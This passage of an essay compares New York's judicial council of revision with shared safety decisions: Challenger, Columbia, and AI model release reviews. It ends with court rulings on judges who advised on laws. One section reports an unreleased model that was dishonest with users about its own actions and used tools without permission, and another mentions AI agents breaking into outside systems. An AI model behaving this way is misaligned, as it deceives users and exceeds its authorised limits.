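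The Assembly referred the objections to a committee of five that included Root and the bill's sponsor, Ulshoeffer. The committee reported on 9 January 1821 that people had always respected the council's opinions, but respected this one less because its members had been so divided. It doubted that the council could object to a bill on "mere opinion, vaguely expressed" about whether the bill was proper or expedient. If the council could do so, the committee argued, it was a third branch of the legislature, able to require a two-thirds vote for every bill. The committee asked whether a body whose members, apart from the governor, were independent of the people should keep "so dangerous an authority".

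*The Second Constitution, 1821* calls the report's tone almost petulant and says the constitution clearly gave the council the power the committee doubted. That reading of the text is right, but the committee's political complaint was stronger than its constitutional one. The governor and two judges had overruled two other judges and both houses of the legislature on whether the people could reconsider their form of government.

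On 15 January the Assembly fell short of the two thirds needed to override the veto. On 13 March the legislature passed a new act that met both of Kent's objections. Voters would first decide whether to hold a convention, and the convention could submit its amendments as a whole or in parts. Voters approved the convention in April. Spencer calculated that the veto had delayed it by only two months, from June to August, and thought the principle important enough to justify the delay. A week after the convention opened, the council's members heard the motion to abolish the council.

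### The unanimous vote and the argument after it

On 3 September 1821, James Tallmadge of Dutchess County presented a motion from the committee that had considered the council. It proposed to abolish the council and give its veto to the governor alone, with the same two-thirds override. The next day Tallmadge said the committee agreed unanimously that the legislative and judicial departments should be entirely distinct. Spencer then described reviewing bills as a painful duty that no judge would be anxious to perform. All 121 delegates present, including Kent, Spencer and Platt, voted for abolition.

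They spent the rest of the week disagreeing about why.

| Delegate | Position | Reason for ending the council |
|---|---|---|
| Tallmadge | Committee chairman | Judges should not decide on citizens' rights before hearing them in court |
| Spencer | Member since 1804 | Judges committed themselves on constitutional questions without hearing counsel, and were exposed to party feeling |
| Van Vechten | Defender of the council | Firm use of the veto had turned a powerful party against the judges and might weaken public trust in the courts |
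| Van Buren | Critic | The judges did not answer to voters, and the work made them politicians |
| Tompkins | Former judge and governor | The council had taken a general power over policy and used it for party ends |
| Root | Legislator | The governor's casting vote in 1820 had caused public indignation |

Spencer's reason is the closest to the objection King and Rutledge had made in 1787, and he had been both a judge and a council member for seventeen years. But he called his objection theoretical, and neither he nor Tallmadge gave an example of a judge's vote in council affecting a ruling. The delegates said much more about party than about prior involvement. This may be because the minutes recorded how each member voted, which made party votes easy to see, while biased interpretations were harder to identify.

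John Duer of Orange County quoted both of Hamilton's objections from Federalist 73 and added his own argument that the veto would draw judges into party politics. To make its veto final, the council needed the support of just over a third of one house. Judges who cared about their vetoes would therefore want reliable friends in the legislature, and would use their influence over lawyers and local politicians to get them. A judge with a party would then bring its loyalties to the bench. Duer expected litigants to begin asking about a judge's politics before a trial. He said he was describing the institution's natural tendency and did not need to prove that any of this had happened yet.

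Platt gave the fullest defence of the council, even though he had voted to abolish it. He believed that no other body would use the veto with as much wisdom and firmness, so abolition would injure the legislative part of the constitution. But it would improve the judicial part by taking the judges out of their quarrels with the legislature. Duer thought it very strange to praise an institution so highly and then vote to destroy it. Platt's position was coherent, though, because he was willing to give up the council's benefit to the laws to end its harm to the judges.

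Tompkins proposed a new council made up of the governor, the attorney general and several able counsellors, who would have the same security of office as supreme court judges but would not be judges. Bills would still have had independent reviewers, but none of them would later have had to interpret a law he had helped to clear. Samuel Young of Saratoga County objected that a governor could already consult the judges, the attorney general and anyone else he liked, and that a new body would weaken his responsibility. The convention rejected the plan without counting votes.

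It also rejected, by 95 votes to 26, Livingston's amendment to let a majority of all the members elected to each house override the governor's veto. Most delegates evidently accepted a strong veto. The new constitution kept the two-thirds rule of 1777 but removed the judges from the veto process. Platt and William Van Ness, another delegate from the supreme court, lost their seats on the bench when it took effect.

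### The council in Illinois

Illinois copied New York's council. From 1818 to 1848, its governor and supreme court judges formed a council of revision, but a majority of the legislature could override it. Livingston cited Illinois and several other states as evidence that New York could safely allow a majority override.

Kent thought that such a rule left hardly any check, because it gave a governor no more power than any legislator on the winning side, who could already ask the house to reconsider the next morning. An Illinois judge therefore faced the same risk of public controversy as a New York judge, with much less chance of stopping the bill. The weaker veto's one advantage over New York's was that it gave judges less reason to build the kind of following that Duer feared, since an Illinois council could not defeat a bill by keeping the loyalty of a third of one house.

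## Does sharing the decision make refusal firmer or blur responsibility?

Wilson and Madison expected judges to give the executive the courage to refuse bad bills. Gerry feared they would give him cover, and Dickinson wanted him to act alone. New York's record cannot settle this, because nobody knows which bills a governor would have vetoed without the council. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 is more informative. Engineers and managers at one company refused together, the managers reversed the decision the same evening, and both groups then had to explain themselves to a presidential commission.

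### The night before the Challenger launch

A shuttle launch needed approval at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts in writing. NASA's project managers reviewed them next, followed by Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight.

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had listed the seal since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After inspectors found a damaged ring in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint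 or the waivers.

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to recommend a safe temperature. He wanted it to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to alert Aldrich.

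The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, two Thiokol engineers, argued hardest against launching. On the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints, leaving jet-black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to seal, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be able to seal.

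The data had a weakness, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Someone on the call therefore questioned whether temperature explained the damage. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not put a number on the danger when asked. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rubber recovers its shape.

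Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president who signed the company's flight approvals, said he could not recommend a launch either. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that point Thiokol had a veto in practice.

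Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the head of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the grease. Both stopped when they saw the managers were not listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager made the decision without polling the engineers. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not.

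At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald had kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida while the line was muted. He argued again after the call, and they told him it was not his concern.

Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy regarded the seals as a project-level issue that the project had resolved. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then agreed to launch, but Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

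### How the refusal gave way

Each group took reassurance from another's agreement. Hardy would launch only if Thiokol approved. When Mulloy and Hardy rejected his reasoning, Lund began to wonder what he had missed. Lucas saw no issue to report because he understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. This was the cover that Gerry had feared, and it could arise without any bad motive. The commission did conclude, however, that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer", though Mason said that Marshall's comments had made little difference to him.

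The burden of proof also shifted during the evening. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

The two sides also had different ideas of how long a refusal would delay launches. Thiokol had first suggested waiting a few hours. Mulloy thought the company was proposing a new rule for every launch, on the eve of one and after 24 successful flights. He also thought that under a 53-degree rule NASA might not be able to launch until April. A reviewer will find it much harder to stop one flight if everyone else in the meeting thinks a whole winter's flights are at stake.

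All this favours Gerry, but it does not refute Madison and Wilson. They wanted to add judges who had secure jobs and a vote, whereas Boisjoly and Thompson had no vote and worked for a company that depended on NASA for business. If Hardy meant what he said, the launch would have stopped if Lund had kept to the engineers' position and had the power to hold the company to it.

Dickinson's remedy would not have been enough either. Moore was clearly the official responsible for the launch, but he could not weigh an objection he had never heard. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch had he known, which is quite believable, even though such claims are easy to make after a disaster. An AI company's chief executive would be in Moore's position if a safety panel reported its conclusion without the argument behind it.

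*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The witnesses knew how the flight had ended, and some had their own conduct to defend. Hardy said the teleconference was much like earlier discussions of flight readiness. If he was right, many similar meetings were followed by safe flights, and no commission examined whether engineers had given way in those too.

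### A separate authority after Columbia

On 1 February 2003, seven more people died when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system of 1986, which had lacked staff, independence and authority. Instead, Warwick reported, it found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

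The board's recommendation, which Spaceflight Now published, called for an independent technical authority that alone could grant waivers from technical standards. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so that it had no stake in the shuttle programme's budget or timetable. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

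These powers cover two decisions that went wrong before Challenger. Mulloy had waived his own constraint, and his project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so Aldrich's office did not receive the reports that an anomaly required. Under the board's plan, people outside the project would have made both decisions. The plan resembles Madison's August proposal more than New York's council, because it gives outsiders their own power to object instead of seats in a meeting where managers can outvote or outlast them.

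NASA carried out part of this. According to BTW Media, the agency created an independent engineering capacity, and an outside task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam. An independent reviewer can refuse to accept a known risk, but nobody yet understood the foam risk well enough to do so.

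In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both went on record against the next shuttle flight because they feared that more foam would come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, openly overruled them and gave his reasons, one of which was that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely in July, which does not prove that Griffin was right. The two dissenters had less power than the board had wanted for its technical authority, since one person could still overrule them. But their objections reached him in full, and everyone knew who had decided. The case shows that advisers can take part in a decision without blurring responsibility for it, provided that they state their own positions and the decision-maker does not claim their agreement.

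### The board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before deployment. In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation. Fortune (2023) had already reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before a New York Times columnist's disturbing conversation with it became famous.

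The accounts of who knew are hard to reconcile. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of it at the time. The advice may have come from staff who never heard that Microsoft had gone ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the test at a board meeting, and Tasha McCauley, a board member, learned of it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had.

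The joint board could not make a refusal firmer because Microsoft ran the Indian test without waiting for its decision. Each company had a partner to share the responsibility with, and the director who should have heard first found out by chance. New York's legislature could not bypass its council in this way. We can't tell from the test how the joint board would have voted, and it might well have approved a small trial.

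### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Employees later said that the company had rushed the safety team through its tests and had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began, according to Windows Central, which cited the Washington Post. The Decoder reported that the team had one week for testing. An OpenAI spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners.

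The Sun Journal printed a fuller defence from an OpenAI representative. He had foreseen that time would be short, and in April he agreed a "fallback plan" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks, arranged for human evaluators in several cities, and warned the newly created Safety Advisory Group that results were coming.

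The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it made refusal easier. A tester who found a serious fault could have asked for a different version on the same day, and the party could still have gone ahead. But the plan could help only if a week was long enough to find the fault. A panel that relies on the testers' results can be no firmer than those results, however independent its members are. Neither account describes the advisory group objecting or asking for more time. Its members may have been satisfied, or they may have seen no point in resisting a date the company had already announced to its guests.

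The complaint came up again in April 2025, before OpenAI released its model o3. Storyboard18 relayed a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that testers recently had only a few days for safety checks that used to take much longer.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before a launch planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said two faults had got worse since the previous model. The model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

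Jain described the decision as a trade-off, telling journalists that a model should stay within the limits of its task without becoming lazy when it meets "friction" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). This is a judgement about how well a product should work as well as how dangerous it is. Dishonesty is not one of the three dangers the advisory group is meant to look for under OpenAI's framework, though it would matter a great deal in a model that can attack computers. The group may have recommended the cancellation, or Jain's own department may have persuaded the chief executive. Beaumont does not name the person or panel that made the final decision.

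The refusal was costly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI was also under pressure to refuse. Its agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These pressures could have made the company firmer even without a panel. The refusal was also narrower than "scrapping" suggests, because OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model.

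Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company gains from selling the best model, and a competitor can take advantage of its caution, so governments should judge whether a model is safe enough to release. This is a stronger version of the argument for an outside technical authority. Such an authority would help most when a panel wants to refuse a release and the chief executive does not. In September 2026 the two seem to have agreed, so that decision does not show whether reviewers inside OpenAI could have stopped a release that Altman wanted.

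Kobie notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations instead of cancelling the release. Reviewers may find limited access easier to win than a refusal, since the company can still earn money and learn from real use. But without a record of the discussion, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer insisted on the limit or the managers wanted it anyway.

Zeff called the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case, but such cases may only seem rare because the public seldom hears of them. If a panel asks for two more weeks and gets them before the company has announced a date, nobody outside the company sees a refusal. New York's council had to send its objections to the legislature, so Platt could count 128 of them. Nobody can make the same count for AI companies, and the known cases come disproportionately from employees unhappy enough to talk and from companies that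 expected credit for their caution.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, three days after OpenAI announced the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first public explanation, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. The Journal reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

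The researchers denied this in their open letter of 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that former colleagues were now afraid to act in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before. The next day OpenAI said an investigation had found a breach of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

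*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' side in more detail. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

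Both explanations could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To decide between them, an outsider would need the wording of the policy, the messages in question, and some idea of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. In its statement on 9 October, OpenAI gave none of these details and said only that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

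The dismissals matter to release panels because the panels depend on people like these three for warnings, though neither account describes the three as panel members or the dispute as one about whether to release a model. Unlike New York's judges, a researcher can be out of a job within days, and colleagues cannot see enough of the evidence to know which conduct led to the dismissal. In the same week, OpenAI had cancelled a major release because its researchers raised concerns internally. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely accurate, other employees may reasonably conclude that it is safe to warn OpenAI and risky to discuss the same danger with an outside evaluator.

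## What courts have ruled about judges who reviewed a law before it passed

An American judge may help write sentencing rules and later apply them, but may not hear the appeal of a prisoner whose execution the judge sought as a prosecutor. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Luxembourg court whose members had advised on the measures in dispute, but accepted a Dutch court that had advised only on the general law behind a disputed decision. New York's judges had no such rulings to guide them when, between 1811 and 1819, they upheld one group of laws that had come before their own council, read another law narrowly, and refused to enforce a third against the people it was meant to bind.

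### New York judges and their own council's laws

In 1798 New York's legislature promised Robert R. Livingston a twenty-year monopoly on steamboats in the state's waters if he could build one that averaged four miles an hour with and against the Hudson's current. Livingston was then the state's chancellor and so had a seat on the council that examined the bill, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Livingston v. Van Ingen, 1812*. Four later acts extended or strengthened the monopoly, which he came to share with the inventor Robert Fulton.

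A rival company then began running a steamboat called the Hope between New York City and Albany. In November 1811 the new chancellor, John Lansing, refused to stop it because he doubted that the monopoly was constitutional. He asked whether a legislature that could grant away steam navigation could do the same with sails and oars. Lansing also sat on the council, which had examined the last of the five acts seven months earlier. He did not mention how he had voted, but if he had let the act pass, he was still willing to question it in court.

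In *Livingston v. Van Ingen*, decided in 1812, Livingston and Fulton appealed to New York's Court for the Correction of Errors, the state's high court of senators and judges. Their lawyer argued that "a succession of legislatures, governors and chancellors" had considered the acts constitutional, and Livingston was one of those chancellors.

James Kent, then chief justice, wrote the best-known opinion. He said the court was not concerned with whether the monopoly was good policy, and that the presumption in favour of the acts was "extremely strong". Five acts in fourteen years had gone through every branch of the state's government without anyone noticing an obvious constitutional fault. He singled out John Jay, the governor in 1798, for the "scrupulous care and profound attention" he had given to constitutional questions in the council. Kent warned that striking down all five acts might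 damage public confidence in the government's intelligence or integrity.

Kent also argued that a state kept any power it had held before the federal Constitution, unless the Constitution gave that power exclusively to Congress or forbade it to the states. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2016), lawyers mostly cite the opinion for its distinction between "internal" and "external" commerce. But Kent put the presumption first, and it rested partly on work he had shared. He had joined the council in February 1798, a month before the first of the five acts, so he was part of the government whose reputation he wanted to protect. He praised Jay's care on the council without mentioning his own seat.

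The Court for the Trial of Impeachments and Correction of Errors reversed Lansing's decision and protected the monopoly. Its report of the case records that Justice Ambrose Spencer was related to some of the parties and gave no opinion. New York's judges therefore accepted family ties as a reason to stay out of a case. Kent and two other justices, Smith Thompson and Joseph Yates, gave opinions even though all three had been on the council when it examined the 1811 act.

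Kent considered the monopoly again as chancellor in 1819, in the New York Court of Chancery's *Ogden v. Gibbons*. He treated the 1812 decision as having settled the monopoly's validity, as far as the state's courts could. The United States Supreme Court ended the monopoly in 1824 because it conflicted with a federal law that licensed coastal ships. Chief Justice Marshall acknowledged that New York's legislature, its Council of Revision and its judges had all thought the acts constitutional. Judges made up most of the council, so its view and the judges' view were not fully independent. Thompson had just joined the Supreme Court and took no part in the case.

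In 1825 a majority of New York's high court held that the 1812 decision did not bind it, according to Cetient's *North River Steamboat Co. v. Livingston*. By then, new judges had replaced Kent, Thompson and Yates. They may have found it easier to abandon a ruling they had not made, but the Supreme Court had also given them a strong reason to do so.

The same justices had been less respectful of a statute in 1811. In *Dash v. Van Kleeck* (Cetient), a debtor left the area in which the sheriff was supposed to keep him, but returned before his creditor sued the sheriff for the escape. The supreme court had ruled in 1809 that a prisoner's return was no defence. The legislature restored the defence in April 1810, when this suit was already under way, and all five justices were on the council at the time. The majority refused to apply the new act to a suit that had already begun. The other two justices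 would have let the sheriff use the defence, and one of them said he had joined the 1809 decision despite finding it "rigid and harsh". A later opinion in *Sayre v. Wisner* (CounselStack) cited the case for the rule that courts should not read a statute as retroactively taking away existing rights.

Chief Justice Spencer, a member of the council since 1804, wrote the opinion in *People v. Platt* (1819), which concerned a dam on the Saranac River that salmon could not pass. Acts of 1801 and 1813, the second passed while Spencer was on the council, required the owners to alter the dam. According to FindLaw's summary, the requirement was unconstitutional as applied to these owners because the state had granted them the land on both banks without reserving any control over the river.

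These decisions count against the simple prediction that judges will defend whatever their council let through. But neither Dash nor Platt required a judge to admit a mistake. The 1810 act did not mention pending suits, and the council could have found the 1813 act sound as a general rule without knowing what one old land grant said. In the steamboat case, ruling against the monopoly would have meant that the council had repeatedly missed a constitutional fault, and the justices who gave opinions upheld the law. The exception is Lansing, who doubted the monopoly in court after sitting on the council that had examined it.

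### What American courts forbid

In July 1793 the Washington administration asked the Supreme Court's justices whether they would advise it on America's duties as a neutral in the war between Britain and France. It had prepared 29 questions about treaties and the law of nations. On 8 August the justices declined. They cited the separation of the three branches of government and their own position as "judges of a court in the last resort", and noted that the Constitution lets the president require opinions from the heads of executive departments. The letter's signers included John Jay, who had sat on New York's council of revision as the state's first chief justice, and James Wilson, who had argued throughout the 1787 convention that judges should share the veto.

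The two men were not necessarily inconsistent, because New York's constitution gave judges a part in legislation and the federal one did not. The refusal proved useful in February 1794, when the Court had to decide in *Glass v. Sloop Betsey* whether France could set up its own courts in the United States to rule on captured ships. That subject was on the list, and the justices had no official opinion on it to defend. Jay was not entirely detached, however, since he had privately sent Alexander Hamilton a draft proclamation of neutrality in April 1793.

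Later decisions are more tolerant than the letter of 1793. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and then planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this. It presumed that officials were honest, and required a challenger to show that, on a realistic view of human psychology, combining the two jobs created too great a risk of bias or prejudgment. The Court reasoned that finding enough evidence to bring a charge is different from finding the charge true. In a footnote, it said that cases in which officials review their own earlier decisions raise problems the doctor's case did not.

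*Mistretta v. United States* (1989) is the closest American case to a council of revision. Congress had created a commission to write sentencing guidelines for federal crimes, and required at least three of its seven voting members to be federal judges. John Mistretta, charged over a cocaine sale, argued that judges could not do this work. The Court ruled eight to one that the work did not undermine the integrity of the judiciary, and that judges who served on the commission could still be impartial in sentencing cases. It compared their position to its own, since it issues the rules of procedure for federal courts and had held in 1946 that it could still rule on their validity.

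Stephen Breyer, one of the first members of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, was on the Supreme Court when it ruled on the commission's sentencing guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005). He voted to uphold them as binding rules but was outvoted. He then wrote the majority opinion that kept them as advice to judges. Three justices who had never been on the commission also voted to uphold the guidelines as binding, so his vote is weak evidence of bias. But a defendant facing a long sentence might reasonably have preferred a judge who had not served on the commission.

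American judges may also sit after publicly taking a position on a legal question. In 1972 William Rehnquist refused to withdraw from *Laird v. Tatum*, a case about army surveillance of civilians, although he had discussed the programme's legality before a Senate committee as a Justice Department lawyer. He argued that a judge with no views on constitutional law would be unqualified rather than impartial. He was right about general views, but he had commented on the case itself, and his vote decided it. In 1974 Congress tightened the recusal statute, which now disqualifies a judge from a case if he or she expressed an opinion on its merits while working for the government.

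In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that a judge may not sit after "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" about the same defendant. Ronald Castille, as Philadelphia's district attorney, had authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams in 1986. Almost thirty years later, a lower court found that the trial prosecutor had withheld evidence and set the death sentence aside. Castille, by then chief justice of Pennsylvania, refused to withdraw and joined his colleagues in restoring it. The Supreme Court held that the Pennsylvania court's unanimity did not matter, because one biased judge can influence the others.

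### Advice and judgment on the same decision

Luxembourg's Conseil d'État once resembled a council of revision in important respects. It advised on every bill and on draft regulations, and a committee of its members also served as the country's administrative court. The law barred committee members from hearing cases they had dealt with in another capacity, but not those they had dealt with as members of the Conseil, which implied that they could judge matters on which they had advised.

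In February 1987 the committee annulled the country's first milk quotas because they discriminated between dairies. The minister drafted new quotas, to apply from 1984, and sent them to the Conseil for advice. The Conseil answered that only a statute could apply them retroactively, and drafted one, which parliament passed. Procola, a dairy that had paid a fine for overproduction, challenged the retroactive quotas. Four of the five judges who dismissed its case had taken part in giving that advice.

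In *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of the right to an impartial tribunal. The same people had served as both advisers and judges "in respect of the same decisions", which was enough to cast doubt on the institution's "structural impartiality". Procola had legitimate grounds to fear that these judges had felt bound by their earlier opinion, and that doubt, "however slight its justification", was enough to establish a breach.

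Luxembourg had a good answer, which was that its committee had no power to strike down a statute, so five new judges would also have had to dismiss the case. The European Court of Human Rights did not address this directly, but it refused to refund the fine of about 4.5 million francs because it saw no causal link between the breach and Procola's defeat. It awarded the dairy 350,000 francs for its costs. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the complaint first, had found no breach, by nine votes to six. Judge De Meyer, who joined the Court's unanimous ruling, had taken a more trusting view in an earlier opinion about a Belgian bar council, which Lexploria reprints. He wrote that courts should presume structural impartiality until someone proves the contrary.

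Luxembourg gave the judicial work to new administrative courts and left the Conseil with its advisory role. The ruling also worried people in France, whose much larger Conseil d'État does both jobs. Read broadly, the ruling could have ended the French arrangement and several others like it. Devedjian, a member of parliament, raised the issue with the justice minister in *Question écrite n° 47499*.

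The Strasbourg court at first seemed to be moving that way. In *McGonnell v. United Kingdom* (2000), a flower grower on the island of Guernsey wanted to live in a converted packing shed on land where the island's development plan did not allow housing. The Bailiff, Guernsey's senior judge, had presided over the island's parliament when it adopted the plan, and five years later he presided over the court that rejected the grower's appeal. The Strasbourg court held that "any direct involvement in the passage of legislation" was likely to cast doubt on the impartiality of a judge who later had to decide whether to allow an exception to it. The grower did not have to show that the Bailiff had spoken or voted for the plan.

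*Kleyn v. Netherlands* (2003) set a limit. The Dutch Council of State had advised on a bill about how the government should plan large transport projects. Its judicial division later heard appeals from people and businesses in the path of a new freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany. The court found no breach, by twelve votes to five, because the advice and the appeals did not concern "the same case" or "the same decision". The advice mentioned the railway only in connection with unclear wording in the bill, and gave no view on anything ministers later decided about the route. The court added that it was less confident than the Dutch government that the Council's safeguards would work in every case.

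*Sacilor-Lormines v. France* (2006) applied the same rule to a mining company. France's Conseil d'État had advised on changes to mining law, including a May 1995 decree described in Lexploria's copy of the judgment. It later ruled on orders requiring the company to deal with dangers left by its old iron mines. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the two roles because general rules and orders to one company were different matters. It still found a breach, because one of the judges became secretary-general of the ministry opposing the company at about the time of the ruling.

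Under these rulings, a court should compare the question the judges advised on with the question they must now decide, whatever the documents are called. If they took a position as advisers on the same issue, one side has grounds to doubt their impartiality. If they commented on a general framework and the lawsuit is about a later decision made under it, the matter is different. The distinction can be thin, because the development plan in McGonnell was also a general framework. But that plan settled how the grower could use his land, while the Dutch bill did not choose a route for any railway.

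France's Conseil d'État both advises on decrees and hears challenges to them. Since 2008, members who took part in advising on a decree may not hear a challenge to it, and a party can ask for the names of the members who advised.

### Sweden's Council on Legislation

Sweden still has judges review bills. Its Council on Legislation, founded in 1909, consists of serving or retired judges from the country's two highest courts. The government must normally consult it on important bills in fields listed in the constitution, such as basic rights. The council considers whether a bill fits the constitution and the rest of the law, is internally consistent, protects legal certainty, and will achieve its stated purpose. It also considers what problems courts may have in applying the bill.

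The council's review provides most of what James Madison and Oliver Ellsworth hoped judges would contribute in 1787, without the veto. The council publishes its opinion, and the government and parliament can ignore it. In 2018 it criticised a bill to let some young asylum seekers stay in Sweden to finish school, saying that the bill had reached the limit of acceptable lawmaking. Parliament passed it anyway. Some lower migration courts refused to apply part of the act until September, when the Migration Court of Appeal ruled that courts could apply it.

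In Sweden, the general rule in the Code of Judicial Procedure determines whether judges can hear a case about a law they reviewed. It disqualifies a judge in any circumstances likely to undermine confidence in the judge's impartiality, so reviewing a law does not automatically rule a judge out of every case about it. Under the reasoning in Kleyn, a judge who had only commented on a bill's drafting could probably hear a case about the resulting act. It would be much harder for a judge who had written that a clause was constitutional to hear a challenge to that clause. Sweden's two highest courts have enough members to replace a judge who withdraws, whereas New York's supreme court had at most five justices, all of whom sat on the council.

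### Approval that ends the argument

A constitution can avoid the problem by preventing the same question from being raised again. Under Harrison's model council, approval of a bill permanently settles its constitutional points, so no judge has to defend or abandon an earlier opinion on them.

Harrison limits this to what lawyers call facial questions, which concern the rule itself and need no facts about particular people. The salmon case falls outside that limit because the fault appeared only when the rule was applied to one family's land grant. A council member who later heard such a case would be answering a new question. Under the present American system, officials may have to decide for themselves whether a statute is constitutional, and they may decline to follow a court's reasoning in cases its judgment does not cover. Under the model, they could do neither on a point the council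 had settled.

Harrison thinks Congress could move part of the way towards this model by reserving constitutional remedies for the Supreme Court and making lower courts wait for its decision. But Congress could not make an unconstitutional statute binding in the period before the Court ruled, or order the president's officials to follow the Court's precedents.

Ireland has had a close equivalent since 1937. The president can refer a bill to the Supreme Court before signing it. If the court finds the bill unconstitutional, the president must refuse to sign, and if the court upholds it, no court may ever question the law's validity. The court gives a single opinion and may not reveal whether anyone dissented, so no judge's individual view is on record. The permanence is the system's main danger, because no court could correct a fault that nobody noticed in the first few weeks. An Irish president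 therefore has reason to sign a doubtful bill and leave it for someone to challenge later.

### Which kinds of earlier involvement courts accept

| Case | Earlier role | Later role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withrow | Investigated a doctor | Decide whether to suspend his licence | Allowed |
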